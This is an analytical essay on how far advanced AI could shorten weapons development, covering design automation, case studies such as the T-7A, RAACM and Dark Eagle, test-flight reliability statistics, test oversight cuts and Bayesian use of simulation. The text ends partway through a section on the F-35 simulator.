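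The time saved would be a little smaller than in these figures, because even a perfect design has to go through some tests to show that the finished missile works. If such tests take one of the three testing years, cutting the redesign rounds from five to two brings the total to 5.1 years instead of 4.5.

Whether two rounds would be enough depends on why prototypes fail. Some fail because people hurried. Tate describes a model of software projects in which a team that rushes does work before finding out what the work should be, and then has to redo it. He also cites a study of space probes, which found that nearly all the partial and complete failures happened when NASA tried to build a probe faster than expected for its complexity. Thousands of AI designers could check a design far more thoroughly without delaying the schedule, so they might prevent many failures of this kind.

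Other faults arise because engineers don't know how the real weapon will behave. Mitchell Institute (2021), a report from a US air power research group, describes deficiencies that could be found only by testing complete, mission-capable aircraft in realistic conditions. An AI might learn more from each test than human engineers do, and so need fewer tests, but someone would still have to build and fly the aircraft.

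### Choosing a weapon that is quick to build

A government can also change this calculation by choosing a different weapon. The US Navy plans to start building its next class of destroyer by 2032, and GAO expects the first ship in the 2040s at the earliest. A new destroyer would therefore be a poor first choice for a state that wanted to exploit a brief lead in AI.

Tate lists seven kinds of weapon that a military can get quickly. Several make use of what already exists. For example, the US Army created the HIMARS rocket launcher by mounting an existing launcher on an existing truck. An AI could search far more such combinations than any human staff, and most of the parts would already have passed their tests.

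However, Tate thinks only three or four of the seven can sometimes give a large technological lead. One is a weapon that is no better than existing ones in most respects but far better in one or two, such as the F-117 stealth aircraft. He warns that such weapons tend to be effective only briefly. Another is a weapon whose main technologies researchers have already demonstrated, such as the Predator drone.

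GAO recommends a related method, in which the military fields a basic version and then improves it in repeated cycles. It also finds that digital design tools help less in a traditional programme that goes through its stages only once. A state with excellent AI designers could therefore still waste much of their speed by fixing every requirement at the start.

The quick routes to a large lead mostly depend on earlier work. Tate points out that someone must have funded a wide range of research over the previous decade for proven technologies to be ready when a programme needs them. A state that had done this could use AGI to turn those technologies into weapons quickly, but any other state would have to do the missing research first, however quickly its AI could design a missile.

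## What AI can shorten in the design of weapons

The imaginary missile programme allowed four years for design and assumed that AI would cut this to about five months. Engineers were automating parts of design long before AGI seemed close, so there is already some evidence about how much time automation can save. It suggests that automation does save time, but on less of a weapons programme than the best-known claims imply.

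### How design automation works

Engineers designing an anti-ship missile first turn the requirements into numbers. The missile might have to fly 300 kilometres, weigh less than 500 kilograms and fit under the wing of a particular aircraft. The engineers also choose which measurements will describe its shape, such as the length of the body, the curve of the nose and the angle of the fins. Each possible design can then be written as a list of perhaps thirty numbers.

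A program generates thousands of these lists. It may start with a few reasonable shapes, vary them at random and keep the best, or it may use a model trained on earlier designs.

Engineers then need to estimate each shape's drag, lift, heating and so on. A full simulation divides the air around the missile into millions of small cells and solves the equations of airflow across all of them, which can take hours. A surrogate model, trained on the results of earlier simulations, skips this calculation and predicts the drag directly from the shape.

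Engineers run the full simulation only on the shapes with the best scores. They often add the results to the surrogate's training data and search again. Once they choose a shape, software converts it into instructions for the machines that will make it. A shape that flies well may be impossible to mould or weld, so it helps to include the factory's limits in the requirements from the start.

### How much time a surrogate saves

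With a surrogate, simulations that took six to eight hours take about a second, according to GovExec's *The right roadmap to defense innovation in space*, an opinion piece by a researcher in the field. That is about 25,000 times faster. The article claims that accuracy hardly suffers but gives no measured error.

The saving on a whole search is much smaller, because engineers first have to produce the training data. Suppose they want to compare 10,000 shapes and a full simulation takes seven hours. Simulating every shape would take 70,000 hours of computing. With a surrogate, they might simulate 1,000 shapes to train it, score all 10,000 in under three hours, and then run full simulations of the best 20. If the surrogate's own running time is negligible, the speed-up is roughly

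N / (M + K)

where N is the number of shapes to compare, M the number of training simulations and K the number of final checks. Here it is 10,000 / 1,020, or about ten. A second missile of a similar kind would gain far more, because engineers could reuse the surrogate and would need only the final checks.

Simulations of different shapes can also run at the same time. On a hundred machines, the search would take about 29 days without a surrogate and three days with one. On ten thousand machines, it would take seven hours without a surrogate and about fourteen with one, because the final checks can't start until the training simulations finish. A state with enormous data centres would therefore save no time by using a surrogate for a search of this size, though it could use one to explore far more designs on the same machines.

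Most of the four years must go on other work, such as agreeing on a design that suits every engineering speciality, writing the missile's software, choosing suppliers and dealing with changes to the requirements. A surrogate could not do this work, but AGI could do much of it. The case for a very large saving in design time therefore depends mainly on AI that can replace engineers, rather than on faster simulation.

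### Where surrogates fail

Nils Thuerey and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich trained neural-network surrogates on simulated airflow around aerofoils, the cross-sections of wings. In the AIAA Journal in 2020, they reported average errors below 3% in pressure and velocity for aerofoils outside the training data.

This figure is the difference between the surrogate and the simulation, so the error against a real wing could be larger. The training data also covered only two-dimensional flow at low speeds, where air barely compresses. It included no examples of the shock waves that form at supersonic speeds. Such a surrogate would still produce a prediction for a missile flying at five times the speed of sound, but the prediction would probably be wrong. Engineers can guard against this by training several surrogates and distrusting their predictions wherever they differ.

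Searching through thousands of designs makes a surrogate's errors more harmful. Suppose it underestimates the drag of some shapes and overestimates that of others. The shapes with the lowest predicted drag will include many that it underestimated, so their actual drag will tend to be higher than predicted. Engineers therefore check these shapes with the full simulation.

The GovExec article argues that more data will not be enough because real-world measurements will never cover every relevant situation. It recommends building physical laws into the surrogate. For example, engineers could design one that always conserves mass, so that air cannot vanish as it passes the missile. This should make predictions more reliable in unfamiliar conditions, but engineers would still not know how quickly an untested nose material burns away.

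A very new weapon is therefore harder to design this way, though not always much harder. If engineers trust the full simulation at the new speeds, they can use it to generate new training data, and a leading AI state would have plenty of computing power for that. The difficulty is serious when nobody knows whether the full simulation is accurate.

### DARPA's attempt to go five times faster

In 2010 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started Adaptive Vehicle Make, a programme to develop complex military vehicles at least five times faster than usual. DARPA took the idea from the chip industry, where designers combine standard blocks on a computer, software checks the result, and a separate factory makes it. The agency paid for design software, a library of digital component models, and factories that could switch quickly between products.

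DARPA planned three public contests to design an amphibious infantry vehicle with these tools. The first, in early 2013, covered the drivetrain and other parts that move the vehicle. More than 1,000 people took part, and a team of three won the $1 million prize. But DARPA never held the final contest, which was to cover the complete vehicle, and a manufacturing institute in Chicago took over much of the software.

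In the contest, a very small team with good software designed a large part of a vehicle in a few months. Nobody used the system to develop a whole vehicle, so the contest did not show that the military could field one five times sooner.

In 1996 the MIT engineer Daniel Whitney had already given a reason to doubt the comparison with chips. The parts of a chip exchange tiny signals and mostly have little other effect on each other. The parts of a vehicle handle much more power, so they heat, shake and strain nearby parts, and an engineer who changes one may have to change several others. AI could keep track of many more of these effects than the software of 2013, so DARPA's experience is weak evidence about what AGI could do. But AI would still need accurate models of the effects, which somebody would have to build.

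### The T-7A: a fast design and a slow aircraft

Boeing and the Swedish company Saab designed the T-7A, a jet for training US Air Force pilots, largely on computers. It took about three years to go from concept to first flight, in December 2016. The Air Force chose it in 2018 and expected to have it in use in 2024.

GAO now reports that operational testing of the jet's first capabilities should finish by April 2028. Most developmental testing should finish by the same month, but some lower-priority tests will continue until May 2029. If this schedule holds, the jet will have taken more than eleven years to go from first flight to the end of its first operational tests, nearly four times as long as it took to go from concept to first flight. The Air Force spent almost two of those eleven years choosing between competing aircraft.

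GAO gives three main reasons for the latest delays: engineers had to do more analysis than planned, the software took longer to finish, and too few aircraft were ready to fly because the programme lacked spare parts and had problems with maintenance staff. AI could have helped with the analysis and the software, but the aircraft waiting for parts would still have been grounded. Boeing thinks the jet needs four more small software releases and then another before it is properly usable, and today's coding models might well speed up that work.

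The T-7A is therefore poor evidence that digital design makes a whole programme fast. It is also a limited test of digital tools. GAO notes that the programme uses a digital model but has no plans for a digital twin or a digital thread. A digital thread connects the data from every stage of a weapon's life so that designers, factory staff and users can all work from it. GAO thinks a twin and a thread could have reduced the risk of starting production before testing was complete.

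### A cruise missile in sixteen weeks

In April 2025, CoAspire and Divergent announced that the Rapidly Adaptable Affordable Cruise Missile (RAACM) had gone from "clean sheet to first flight in 16 weeks" (Divergent, 2025). RAACM is a small missile that aircraft can carry in place of a 500-pound bomb. CoAspire, a Virginia company, is its developer, and Divergent, a Californian firm, makes its structure.

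The companies used most of the steps described above. Divergent's software adjusted CoAspire's design to hold as much fuel as possible while staying strong enough to fly and cheap enough to make. It then generated instructions for 3D printers and for the robots that assembled the printed parts. The first fuselages, wings and fins were due within ten weeks, and complete test missiles were due to begin ground tests within fourteen.

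According to the announcement, Divergent started from CoAspire's own missile design, so the design was not entirely new. Navy SBIR (2024), the US Navy office that funds research by small companies, reported that CoAspire had begun work on a guided training bomb in 2020 and reused some of its internal components in RAACM. The Air Force had issued a contract for the missile in April 2023, and CoAspire was still finishing the design in May 2024.

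RAACM later became one of the missiles in the Air Force's Extended Range Attack Munition (ERAM) programme, which is meant to supply cheap cruise missiles to Ukraine and US forces. HigherGov, a site that compiles US contract data, lists the prototype and production agreements.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2020 | CoAspire starts the training bomb that later provides parts |
| April 2023 | The Air Force issues the RAACM contract |
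| May 2024 | CoAspire is still finishing the design |
| October 2024 | The Air Force signs an ERAM prototype agreement worth up to $43.6 million |
| April 2025 | The companies announce the 16-week result |
| December 2025 | The Air Force signs a production agreement worth up to $221.9 million |

RAACM took two years and eight months to go from its first contract to the production agreement. That is still quick compared with AMRAAM, which took more than eight and a half years to go from the start of its prototype contest to approval for production, though AMRAAM was a much more demanding missile.

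Much work also remains after a missile's first flight. In April 2026, TWZ's *New Low-Cost Cruise Missile Features Tomahawk-Like Range* (2026) reported that RAACM was in production but described flight trials only from an A-4, an old attack jet operated by a contractor. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Tests ‘Rusty Dagger’ Extended-Range Missile* describes the next steps for a competing ERAM missile, Rusty Dagger. Military teams practised loading it onto an F-16, checked that missile and aircraft worked together, and flew test missions with it. The Air Force also had to test whether an ERAM warhead would explode as intended. It ran that test in January 2026, less than 16 months after the programme's first contract, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances standoff cruise missile program with live-fire test* (2026).

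Even then, the military needs enough missiles to affect the fighting. The two makers planned to deliver 840 by the end of October 2026, according to UNN's *Ukraine to receive first 10 ERAM missiles from US in October* (2025), which cites Aviation Week. Peck (2026) reported in *US Air Force asks industry for new cruise missile for Ukraine* that in November 2026 the Air Force was looking for companies to mass-produce ERAM. UNN's *The United States is preparing more than 1,000 new ERAM cruise missiles* (2026) notes that nobody had officially confirmed that Ukraine was firing the missiles from its F-16s.

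Some commentators have stretched the 16-week claim much further. Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and two other former officials cite it in The Daily Signal's *AI Isn’t the Future of Our National Security. It’s the Present* and write that "weapons systems are fielded in weeks rather than years". RAACM had flown in 16 weeks, by the companies' count, but it had not reached the forces.

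It is also unclear how much of the speed came from AI. In March 2026 testimony to the Senate about ERAM and a related group of cheap missiles, Brigadier General Robert Lyons, who runs weapons buying for the Air Force, said that six different designs had flown within four to seven months of a contract. He credited simpler buying procedures, among other things. Divergent's system is unlikely to be the main reason all six flew that quickly, unless the other makers had something similar.

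RAACM is also modest by design, flying below the speed of sound and using commercial parts wherever it can. CoAspire wanted it to cost roughly $300,000, according to Trimble's *Fresh Approach Ushers In New Era For Mass-Produced Cruise Missiles*, while TWZ gives $3.64 million as the price of an anti-ship Tomahawk. The missile is a good example of the quick routes that Tate describes, in which developers combine things that already work. It offers much less evidence about weapons that depend on new physics or materials, the kind a state might need for a decisive advantage.

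### Why so few programmes use the best digital tools

Few major US weapons programmes have or plan digital tools that meet GAO's standard for good practice, though such tools might save time. Of the 48 programmes GAO asked, only four had or planned a digital twin of the whole weapon that met the standard, and all four were still working out how to carry out their plans. Another four planned something they called a digital twin but would not feed it live data, so GAO regards it as an ordinary model. Seven had or planned a digital thread that met the standard.

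Some programmes are too old for the Pentagon's digital engineering requirement, which covers only those that began after 21 December 2023 and allows exemptions even for these. Officials from other programmes told GAO that a digital twin needs a lot of money and skilled staff at the start, and that building the model, checking it and connecting it to older systems takes a long time. Contractors may own the necessary data and refuse to share it. A digital thread is also less useful on classified networks, because it works best when many people can see the same data and those networks restrict access.

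AGI would remove some of these obstacles. Skilled labour would no longer be scarce, and connecting incompatible databases is the kind of tedious software work that AI already does fairly well. Ownership and secrecy would be harder to overcome, though a government that feared losing a war could buy the data or change the rules. The low numbers therefore reflect how the Pentagon works more than the limits of the technology. The benefits of full digital engineering remain mostly unproven in US weapons programmes.

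The Army's new assault aircraft, FLRAA, will be one of the better tests. The Army calls it a "pathfinder" for digital engineering, and it is one of the four programmes with an acceptable plan for a digital twin. The Army received two virtual prototypes in July 2025. The manufacturer is now building physical ones, and the programme plans the first flight for early 2028, about two and a half years after the virtual ones arrived.

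The aircraft has also grown heavier than planned. Engineers have found ways to reduce the weight, but Army leaders want the first physical prototype at least three months early, and officials told GAO that this has made it harder to include the changes in time. Faster designers could finish more of these changes before the manufacturer had to start cutting metal.

### Lower cost and shorter time

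Some advocates of design automation emphasise saving money rather than time. Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture, which he thinks could endanger nuclear deterrence. As evidence, he breaks down the spending of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026).

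| Type of spending | Share of total | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Mostly engineers' pay and analysis, plus propellant, test sites and hardware |
| Sales, general and administrative | 21–22% | Finance, legal work, contracts, compliance |
| Cost of revenues | 31–51% | Technicians, manufacturing engineers, materials, components |

Pimpale concludes that aerospace is "a remarkably white-collar profession", and the figures support him. If AI did everything in the first two rows for free, the companies would still have to pay the third, the cost of revenues. Their total costs would fall to between 31% and 51% of the present level, a two- to threefold reduction. For a tenfold reduction, they would also have to cut the cost of revenues by between two thirds and four fifths.

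That could happen, since the third row includes engineers' pay and the prices of bought components. Pimpale gives the example of a star tracker, a device that tells a satellite which way it is pointing. It can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the rest pays for development and for tests that show it will work in space, and makers sell too few to spread these costs over many units. By the same reasoning, cheaper design would save less on a missile that a factory makes in the tens of thousands, because each missile carries only a small share of the design cost.

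These percentages don't measure time. Employing a hundred engineers for a month may cost far more than running one machine for a year, but the year-long run delays the programme more. If AI replaced the engineers who design a star tracker, the device might become much cheaper but take just as long to test.

Cheaper design can still save time indirectly. A government that spends less on engineers can buy more prototypes and test them at the same time. It can also develop several competing missiles at once, as the Air Force did with ERAM, and drop those that fail. To gain much from this, it needs factories that can build the extra prototypes and enough test ranges to fly them on.

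## Why weapons are tested physically, and how many tests it takes

Even if cheaper design let a government buy ten times as many prototypes, its engineers would still have to fly them. Testing took three of the imaginary missile's twelve years, and faster thinking alone did little to shorten it. How much shorter testing could get depends on what engineers learn from each flight and how many flights they need.

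### What a calculation can miss

Engineers can calculate only the effects they have thought of. The US Navy entered the Second World War with a torpedo, the Mark 14, that it had barely tested with live warheads because torpedoes were expensive. Submarine captains soon reported that well-aimed shots were failing to sink ships. In June 1942, officers in Australia fired several torpedoes through a fishing net and found that they ran about three metres too deep. Once crews allowed for this, many torpedoes exploded too early because of a faulty magnetic trigger. Crews switched the trigger off in 1943, then found that the ordinary firing pin often jammed when a torpedo hit a ship squarely. They could not have discovered this while torpedoes were passing under their targets. The Navy had no reliable version until late 1943, nearly two years after the United States entered the war.

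Parts that work separately may also fail together. A hypersonic missile flies at more than five times the speed of sound, and its surface can reach 3,000°F (about 1,650°C). The heat can warp the skin, which changes the airflow and therefore how the skin heats, while nearby electronics must stay cool. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army’s Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026) cites a Congressional Budget Office study that concluded such missiles need extensive flight testing for reasons like these.

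Factory defects, such as a crack in the propellant or a poor solder joint, can make a well-designed missile fail. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*, GAO linked a delay in the Army's hypersonic missile to "missing, inconsistent, and unclear work standards". Because the first prototypes are largely handmade, their successful flights don't prove that the factory makes the missile properly, so testers also have to fire samples from the production line.

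Soldiers may also reject equipment that works as designed. The US Army spent seven years on an augmented-reality headset and produced almost 10,000 of the first two versions. GAO reports that soldiers found them difficult to wear and no better than existing equipment, so the Army is keeping them all in storage. The Army had skipped operational testing of the second version. Trying on a headset takes hours, so tests of this kind need not cause much delay.

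Opponents are harder to test against because they adapt. Ukraine's US-made Excalibur artillery shells, which steer by satellite signals, were very accurate at first, but Russian jamming later made them so inaccurate that Ukraine largely stopped using them. Testers can jam a shell's signals on a test range, but they have to guess which methods an enemy will use.

### Counting the flights

If a missile works with probability R on each flight, independently of the others, the chance that n flights all succeed is Rⁿ. A missile that works 90% of the time has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row, so five straight successes are weak evidence that a missile is more than 90% reliable.

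A buyer who wants to show reliability R with confidence C has to make such luck rare. A missile that falls short of R should have at most a 1 − C chance of passing every test, so

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(R) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 90% reliability with 90% confidence, the right-hand side is 2.303 / 0.105, or about 21.9, so the buyer needs 22 flights without a failure.

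| Reliability and confidence | Flights if none fails | At one a month | At one a week | Flights if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% at 90% | 22 | 1 year 10 months | 5 months | 38 |
| 95% at 95% | 59 | 4 years 11 months | 1 year 2 months | 93 |
| 99% at 95% | 299 | 24 years 11 months | 5 years 9 months | 473 |

The last column allows for one failure. The chance of passing by luck is then Rⁿ + n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹, where the second term is the chance of exactly one failure, and the buyer again needs this to be at most 1 − C. At one flight a month, a single failure adds 16 months of testing for the easiest requirement and 14.5 years for the hardest. Failures are also likely, since even a missile that works 95% of the time has only about a one in three chance of succeeding 22 times in a row.

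These figures assume that engineers don't change the missile after a failure. If they redesign it, the earlier flights were of a different missile, and on the strictest view they no longer count. In practice, engineers treat earlier flights, ground tests and simulations as partial evidence, so they need fewer new flights.

A government in a hurry could also accept much less proof that a missile works. Five test flights have a 97% chance of exposing a fault that affects half of all missiles, but only a 23% chance of exposing one that affects one missile in twenty. The first few flights therefore tend to find the worst faults. If 60% of the missiles work, firing two at each target gives an 84% chance that at least one works, but only if the missiles fail independently. Firing two Mark 14 torpedoes did not help when both ran too deep.

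A decisive strike might need far higher reliability. Suppose a state has to destroy 100 missile launchers at once and fires one missile at each. Even if 99% of its missiles work, the chance that all 100 work is only 37%. With two missiles for each launcher, the chance that every launcher gets at least one working missile rises to 99%, again assuming the missiles have no fault in common.

### Two hypersonic missiles

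Real programmes often make far fewer flights than the table requires. The US Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon, also called Dark Eagle, uses a rocket to accelerate an unpowered glider to hypersonic speed. The Army planned to give a unit its first missiles in fiscal 2023, after only three flight tests. The dates below come from the Congressional Research Service, GAO, a Defense News report republished by the University of Arizona (2025), and El Cronista's *United States completes deployment of its new hypersonic missile*.

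| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2021 | An Army unit receives all its equipment except the missiles |
| October 2021 | The rocket fails before it can release the glider |
| June 2022 | A test of the whole missile fails |
| 2023 | The Army aborts several tests and misses its autumn delivery date |
| June 2024 | The Pentagon announces a successful flight of more than 2,000 miles |
| Late 2024 | The missile flies successfully from its own launcher for the first time |
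| March 2026 | Another launch succeeds |
| November 2026 | The Army says the first battery has everything it needs to fight |

Two years passed between the second failure and the first success. Engineers learned nothing from the October 2021 failure about how the glider would fly, because the glider never separated from the rocket.

GAO reports that the Army and the Navy, which share the missile, paused production because of the failed flights until a flight succeeded. The second battery is due to receive a slightly modified missile, and production problems later delayed its testing until early 2026.

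In 2025, GAO expected the eight missiles for one Dark Eagle battery to take 11 months to build, according to European Security & Defence (2025). Freedom Bunker's *Army Declares Dark Eagle Hypersonic Battery “Ready To Go” After Three Years* (2026) cites a later GAO estimate that the factory can make at most six or seven a year, and gives a price of about $15 million each. At seven a year, the missiles for 22 test flights would take more than three years to build and cost $330 million, and those for 59 flights would take more than eight years. Having a test range available every week would therefore do little to speed up Dark Eagle's testing. Army and Navy officials complained that the factory's work instructions were "too complex for the average worker to follow". An AI could probably write clearer ones, so it might directly speed up some of the physical work.

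Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (March 2026) reported that the Pentagon's testing office would not have enough data to judge the missile until early 2027. The Army declared the first battery ready anyway. Three successes in a row give 90% confidence only that the missile works at least 46% of the time. In the spring, before the battery was ready, US commanders had asked to send the missile to the Middle East for possible use against Iran. A rival therefore can't count on a leading state to finish testing a weapon before using it, though such a state would have few missiles and little idea of how many would work.

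The US Air Force has cut the planned test flights of its Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile (HACM) from seven to five to try to protect its timetable. The missile's air-breathing engine works only at high speed, so a rocket accelerates it first. The first flight test slipped from 2024 to 2025 and then to 2026, according to the Hindi news outlet Aaj Tak's *अमेरिका ने ऑस्ट्रेलिया में किया HACM हाइपरसोनिक क्रूज मिसाइल का परीक्षण*. Even with fewer flights planned, officials told GAO that the schedule still had "effectively zero margin". Of the 13 missiles in this phase, seven are for tests, four are spares and two would be left for combat. If all five flights succeed, the Air Force will have 90% confidence only that the missile is at least 63% reliable.

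The Australian air force released the first HACM over an Australian range, according to Eurasia Review's *U.S. Military Advances Hypersonic Development*. The US Air Force has not confirmed whether the missile reached its planned top speed, according to La Opinión's *La Fuerza Aérea de EE. UU. prueba el misil hipersónico HACM* (2026), and Aaj Tak says it is unclear whether the missile flew under its own power. Programme officials want at least three flights before the Air Force decides whether to buy HACM in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The Air Force has already asked for $404 million to buy a first batch.

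### What a flight needs

Engineers test as much as they can on the ground first. A shock tunnel can reproduce the speed and heat of hypersonic flight, but usually for only a few thousandths of a second. Other wind tunnels run for longer but reproduce only some of the conditions. No tunnel can expose a full-size missile to all the conditions of a flight lasting several minutes.

A test flight needs a long, empty corridor. Dark Eagle has a reported range of 1,725 miles, so the Army tests it over the ocean and has to keep ships and aircraft away. Radars, cameras and radio receivers must follow the missile for as much of the route as possible, because the flight destroys it and leaves engineers with only the data. In March 2026, Army Recognition described a specialised observation aircraft that had crossed the Pacific from Hawaii through Guam to a range in South Australia, possibly for a HACM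 test.

Some weapons also have to be tested against realistic targets. To test an interceptor against a modern missile, engineers need a target that flies like one, and a successful test may destroy both the interceptor and the target.

Small weapons are much easier to test. According to GAO, the Army plans to use up 240 missiles testing a replacement for Stinger, a short-range anti-aircraft missile. Missiles that fly only a few kilometres don't have to be tested over an ocean, and testers can fire several in a day at one range. A state leading in AI could therefore test small, cheap weapons quickly, but testing a new long-range missile might take years.

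The Pentagon has several projects to make hypersonic flights more frequent. Its MACH-TB programme pays companies to carry experiments on commercial rockets. SkyRange is converting Global Hawk drones to track missiles in place of ships, which can take weeks to get into position. In February 2026 the launch company Rocket Lab carried a 3.5-metre hypersonic aircraft called DART AE for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, according to the Australian Space Agency. Its Australian maker designed it to test engines, materials, sensors and guidance in flight. Long before engineers have a complete missile, they can use such flights to find out whether a new nose material survives. They would still need to fly the complete missile, because its parts might interfere with each other.

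### What money can buy

Lavelle argues in his Modern War Institute essay that test capacity limits how fast the United States can develop weapons, so he wants more of it. A rich and frightened state might raise this limit many times over.

Much of the limit is money. A government can buy more tracking drones, launch sites and targets, and it can choose missiles that are cheap enough to use up in tests. The US start-up Castelion designed its Blackbeard hypersonic missile for large-scale production at a comparatively low cost, according to Eurasia Review. The Navy carried one on a fighter in an early test in September 2026. At an illustrative price of $500,000 each, 59 missiles would cost about as much as two Dark Eagles. Ten ranges that each flew one missile a week could finish 59 flights in six weeks and 299 in thirty weeks.

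The state would first have to build the ranges and the factory, so this plan works best for a state that starts before its AI pulls ahead. The state also needs space for testing. The United States can use the Pacific Ocean and Australia's deserts, but a small country might have nowhere to test a long-range missile without flying it over its neighbours.

Extra ranges don't remove the wait between finding a fault and flying a corrected missile. If engineers fly ten missiles of the same design on the same day, all ten have the same fault, and the next fault may stay hidden until they fix it. Suppose a new missile has five serious faults, each hidden until the previous one is fixed. Each takes two months to diagnose and design a fix for, and another two months to build the fix and prepare for flight. Removing all five takes 20 months, however many ranges are free. If AI cut diagnosis and design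 to a week per fault, the work would still take about 11 months. A rich state could save more time by building several corrected versions at once, one for each likely cause, and flying them all.

Some tests take a long time because they measure slow changes. To learn whether propellant will crack after five years in a hot depot, engineers can heat samples to age them faster, but the extra heat may cause damage that ordinary storage would not. A state that meant to use its missiles within months could ignore aging that takes years.

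Frequent testing can also reveal a weapon to rivals. A rival can track long-range flights with satellites and ships, so it would probably notice if a state went from three flights a year to one a week. It might then learn how the missile flies and start work on a defence.

### Testing with less oversight

A government can also try to save time by checking its weapons less thoroughly. In May 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a deep cut to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created to judge independently whether new weapons work. By law, the office approves test plans and reports results for programmes that cost more than $525 million to develop or $3 billion to buy, according to Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025). The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test teams.

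Hegseth said the cut would remove redundant work and save more than $300 million a year. Unnamed sources told Defense News that the cut was also made because the office had decided to oversee Golden Dome, the president's missile defence project, and officials worried that this would slow the project down and make it more expensive.

Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes a GAO audit that shows the effects so far. Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, though it was back up to 45 by September 2025. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. Part of that drop was harmless, because some programmes had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled others. But the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects on a faster buying route, and its staff warned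 that the armed services could use this route to avoid legally required tests. Staff also had to assess weapons outside their fields and reported a lack of expertise in electronic warfare, such as jamming.

GAO (2026) adds that a halted support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. The office has since removed its reports from public view. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), a defence official justified the removal by saying that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US military weaknesses.

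GAO concluded that weapons with "undocumented shortfalls" were now more likely to reach troops, but it did not identify a case where this had happened. It is also unclear whether the staff cut has saved any time. A smaller office may raise fewer objections, but it does not make test ranges available sooner or speed up missile production. Dark Eagle missed another delivery target in September 2025, four months after Hegseth's order, and its factory was still struggling to build enough missiles.

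## How far simulation can replace tests

Dark Eagle's factory can build at most seven missiles a year, so replacing one test flight with a simulation would save the programme nearly two months. The argument that delay protects rivals holds only if simulation cannot replace most flights. Whether it can depends on how far engineers can trust a simulation of a weapon that nobody has flown.

### Two ways for a simulation to be wrong

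Suppose a student writes a program to predict how long a ball takes to fall 20 metres. The program ignores air resistance and updates the ball's speed and height in steps of a tenth of a second. It gives 2.07 seconds, slightly more than the exact solution to its equations, which is 2.02 seconds. When the student shortens the steps to a hundredth of a second, the program also gives 2.02. Checking that a program solves its equations correctly is called verification.

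To validate the program, the student has to drop a real ball. A steel ball five centimetres across takes about 2.03 seconds to fall, very close to the prediction. A table-tennis ball takes almost three seconds, because air slows a light ball much more. Checking the code would not have revealed this error, because the program correctly solves equations that are wrong for a table-tennis ball.

The student can add a term for air resistance and adjust it until the program's predictions match how the table-tennis ball fell. The new version should work for other light balls dropped from similar heights. It would fail for a rifle bullet, because air resistance rises sharply near the speed of sound and the student has no measurements from those speeds.

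Engineers adjust missile simulations in much the same way. After matching a simulation to flights at three times the speed of sound, they can reasonably trust it for a slightly longer, faster missile. At much higher speeds, air molecules near the nose break apart and the surface may burn away. Two simulations that gave similar results for every earlier flight may differ widely at those speeds, and only new measurements can show which is more accurate.

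A weapon new enough to be decisive would probably have this problem somewhere in its design, though not necessarily throughout. For example, a missile may combine a familiar motor and airframe with one unfamiliar material, so engineers can concentrate their physical tests on that material and its effects on the parts around it.

### What a good simulation is worth in flights

Testers can count a trusted simulation as part of the evidence that a missile works. Without one, a buyer who wants 90% confidence that a missile is at least 90% reliable needs 22 flights without a failure. Bayesian statistics can reduce that number. Before the first flight, testers set a prior, which is how likely they think each possible level of reliability is, and they update it after every flight.

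A convenient prior is the beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Each success adds one to a, and each failure adds one to b. Suppose simulations and ground tests justify a prior of Beta(10, 1). On average it puts the missile's reliability R at 10/11, or 91%, and it gives a 65% chance that the missile already meets the 90% requirement. After n flights without a failure, the distribution is Beta(10 + n, 1), and the chance that the missile falls short is

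P(R < 0.9) = 0.9¹⁰⁺ⁿ

The buyer needs this to be at most 0.1, so 10 + n must be at least 22, and twelve flawless flights are enough. For Dark Eagle, the factory could build the test missiles in about 21 months instead of 38, and the Army would save $150 million.

The same prior helps much less with a strict requirement. For 95% confidence in 99% reliability, it cuts the number of flights needed from 299 to 289. To cut it to 12, the buyer would need a prior of Beta(287, 1). That means being 94% sure before the first flight that the missile meets the requirement, so nearly all the evidence would have to come from simulation.

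If the prior is too optimistic, engineers will require too few test flights and may accept an unreliable missile. A missile that works only 80% of the time has a 0.7% chance of passing 22 flights in a row, but a 7% chance of passing 12. Engineers therefore need to base the prior on measurements. They could use the simulation to predict how earlier missiles would fly, record the predictions, and then count how many of the actual failures it predicted. Ground tests also provide evidence for the prior.

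Running the simulation a million more times adds little evidence that a missile will work, because every run repeats the same assumptions. Engineers improving an old missile can compare the simulation with a long record of flights, but those building a radically new one may have almost no flights to compare it with. They would struggle to justify counting the simulation as equal to ten flight tests.

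### The F-35 waited years for its simulator

Sometimes a simulation is the only practical test. Before approving full-rate production of the F-35 fighter, the Pentagon wanted to know how the aircraft would perform against modern enemy weapons that US test ranges lack. The military therefore built the Joint Simulation Environment at a naval air station in Maryland, where pilots fight simulated battles.

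*F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the fiscal 2023 review of the programme by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), describes the 64 trials. The pilots defended against enemy aircraft in 11 trials and against cruise missiles in 22. The other 31 combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences.

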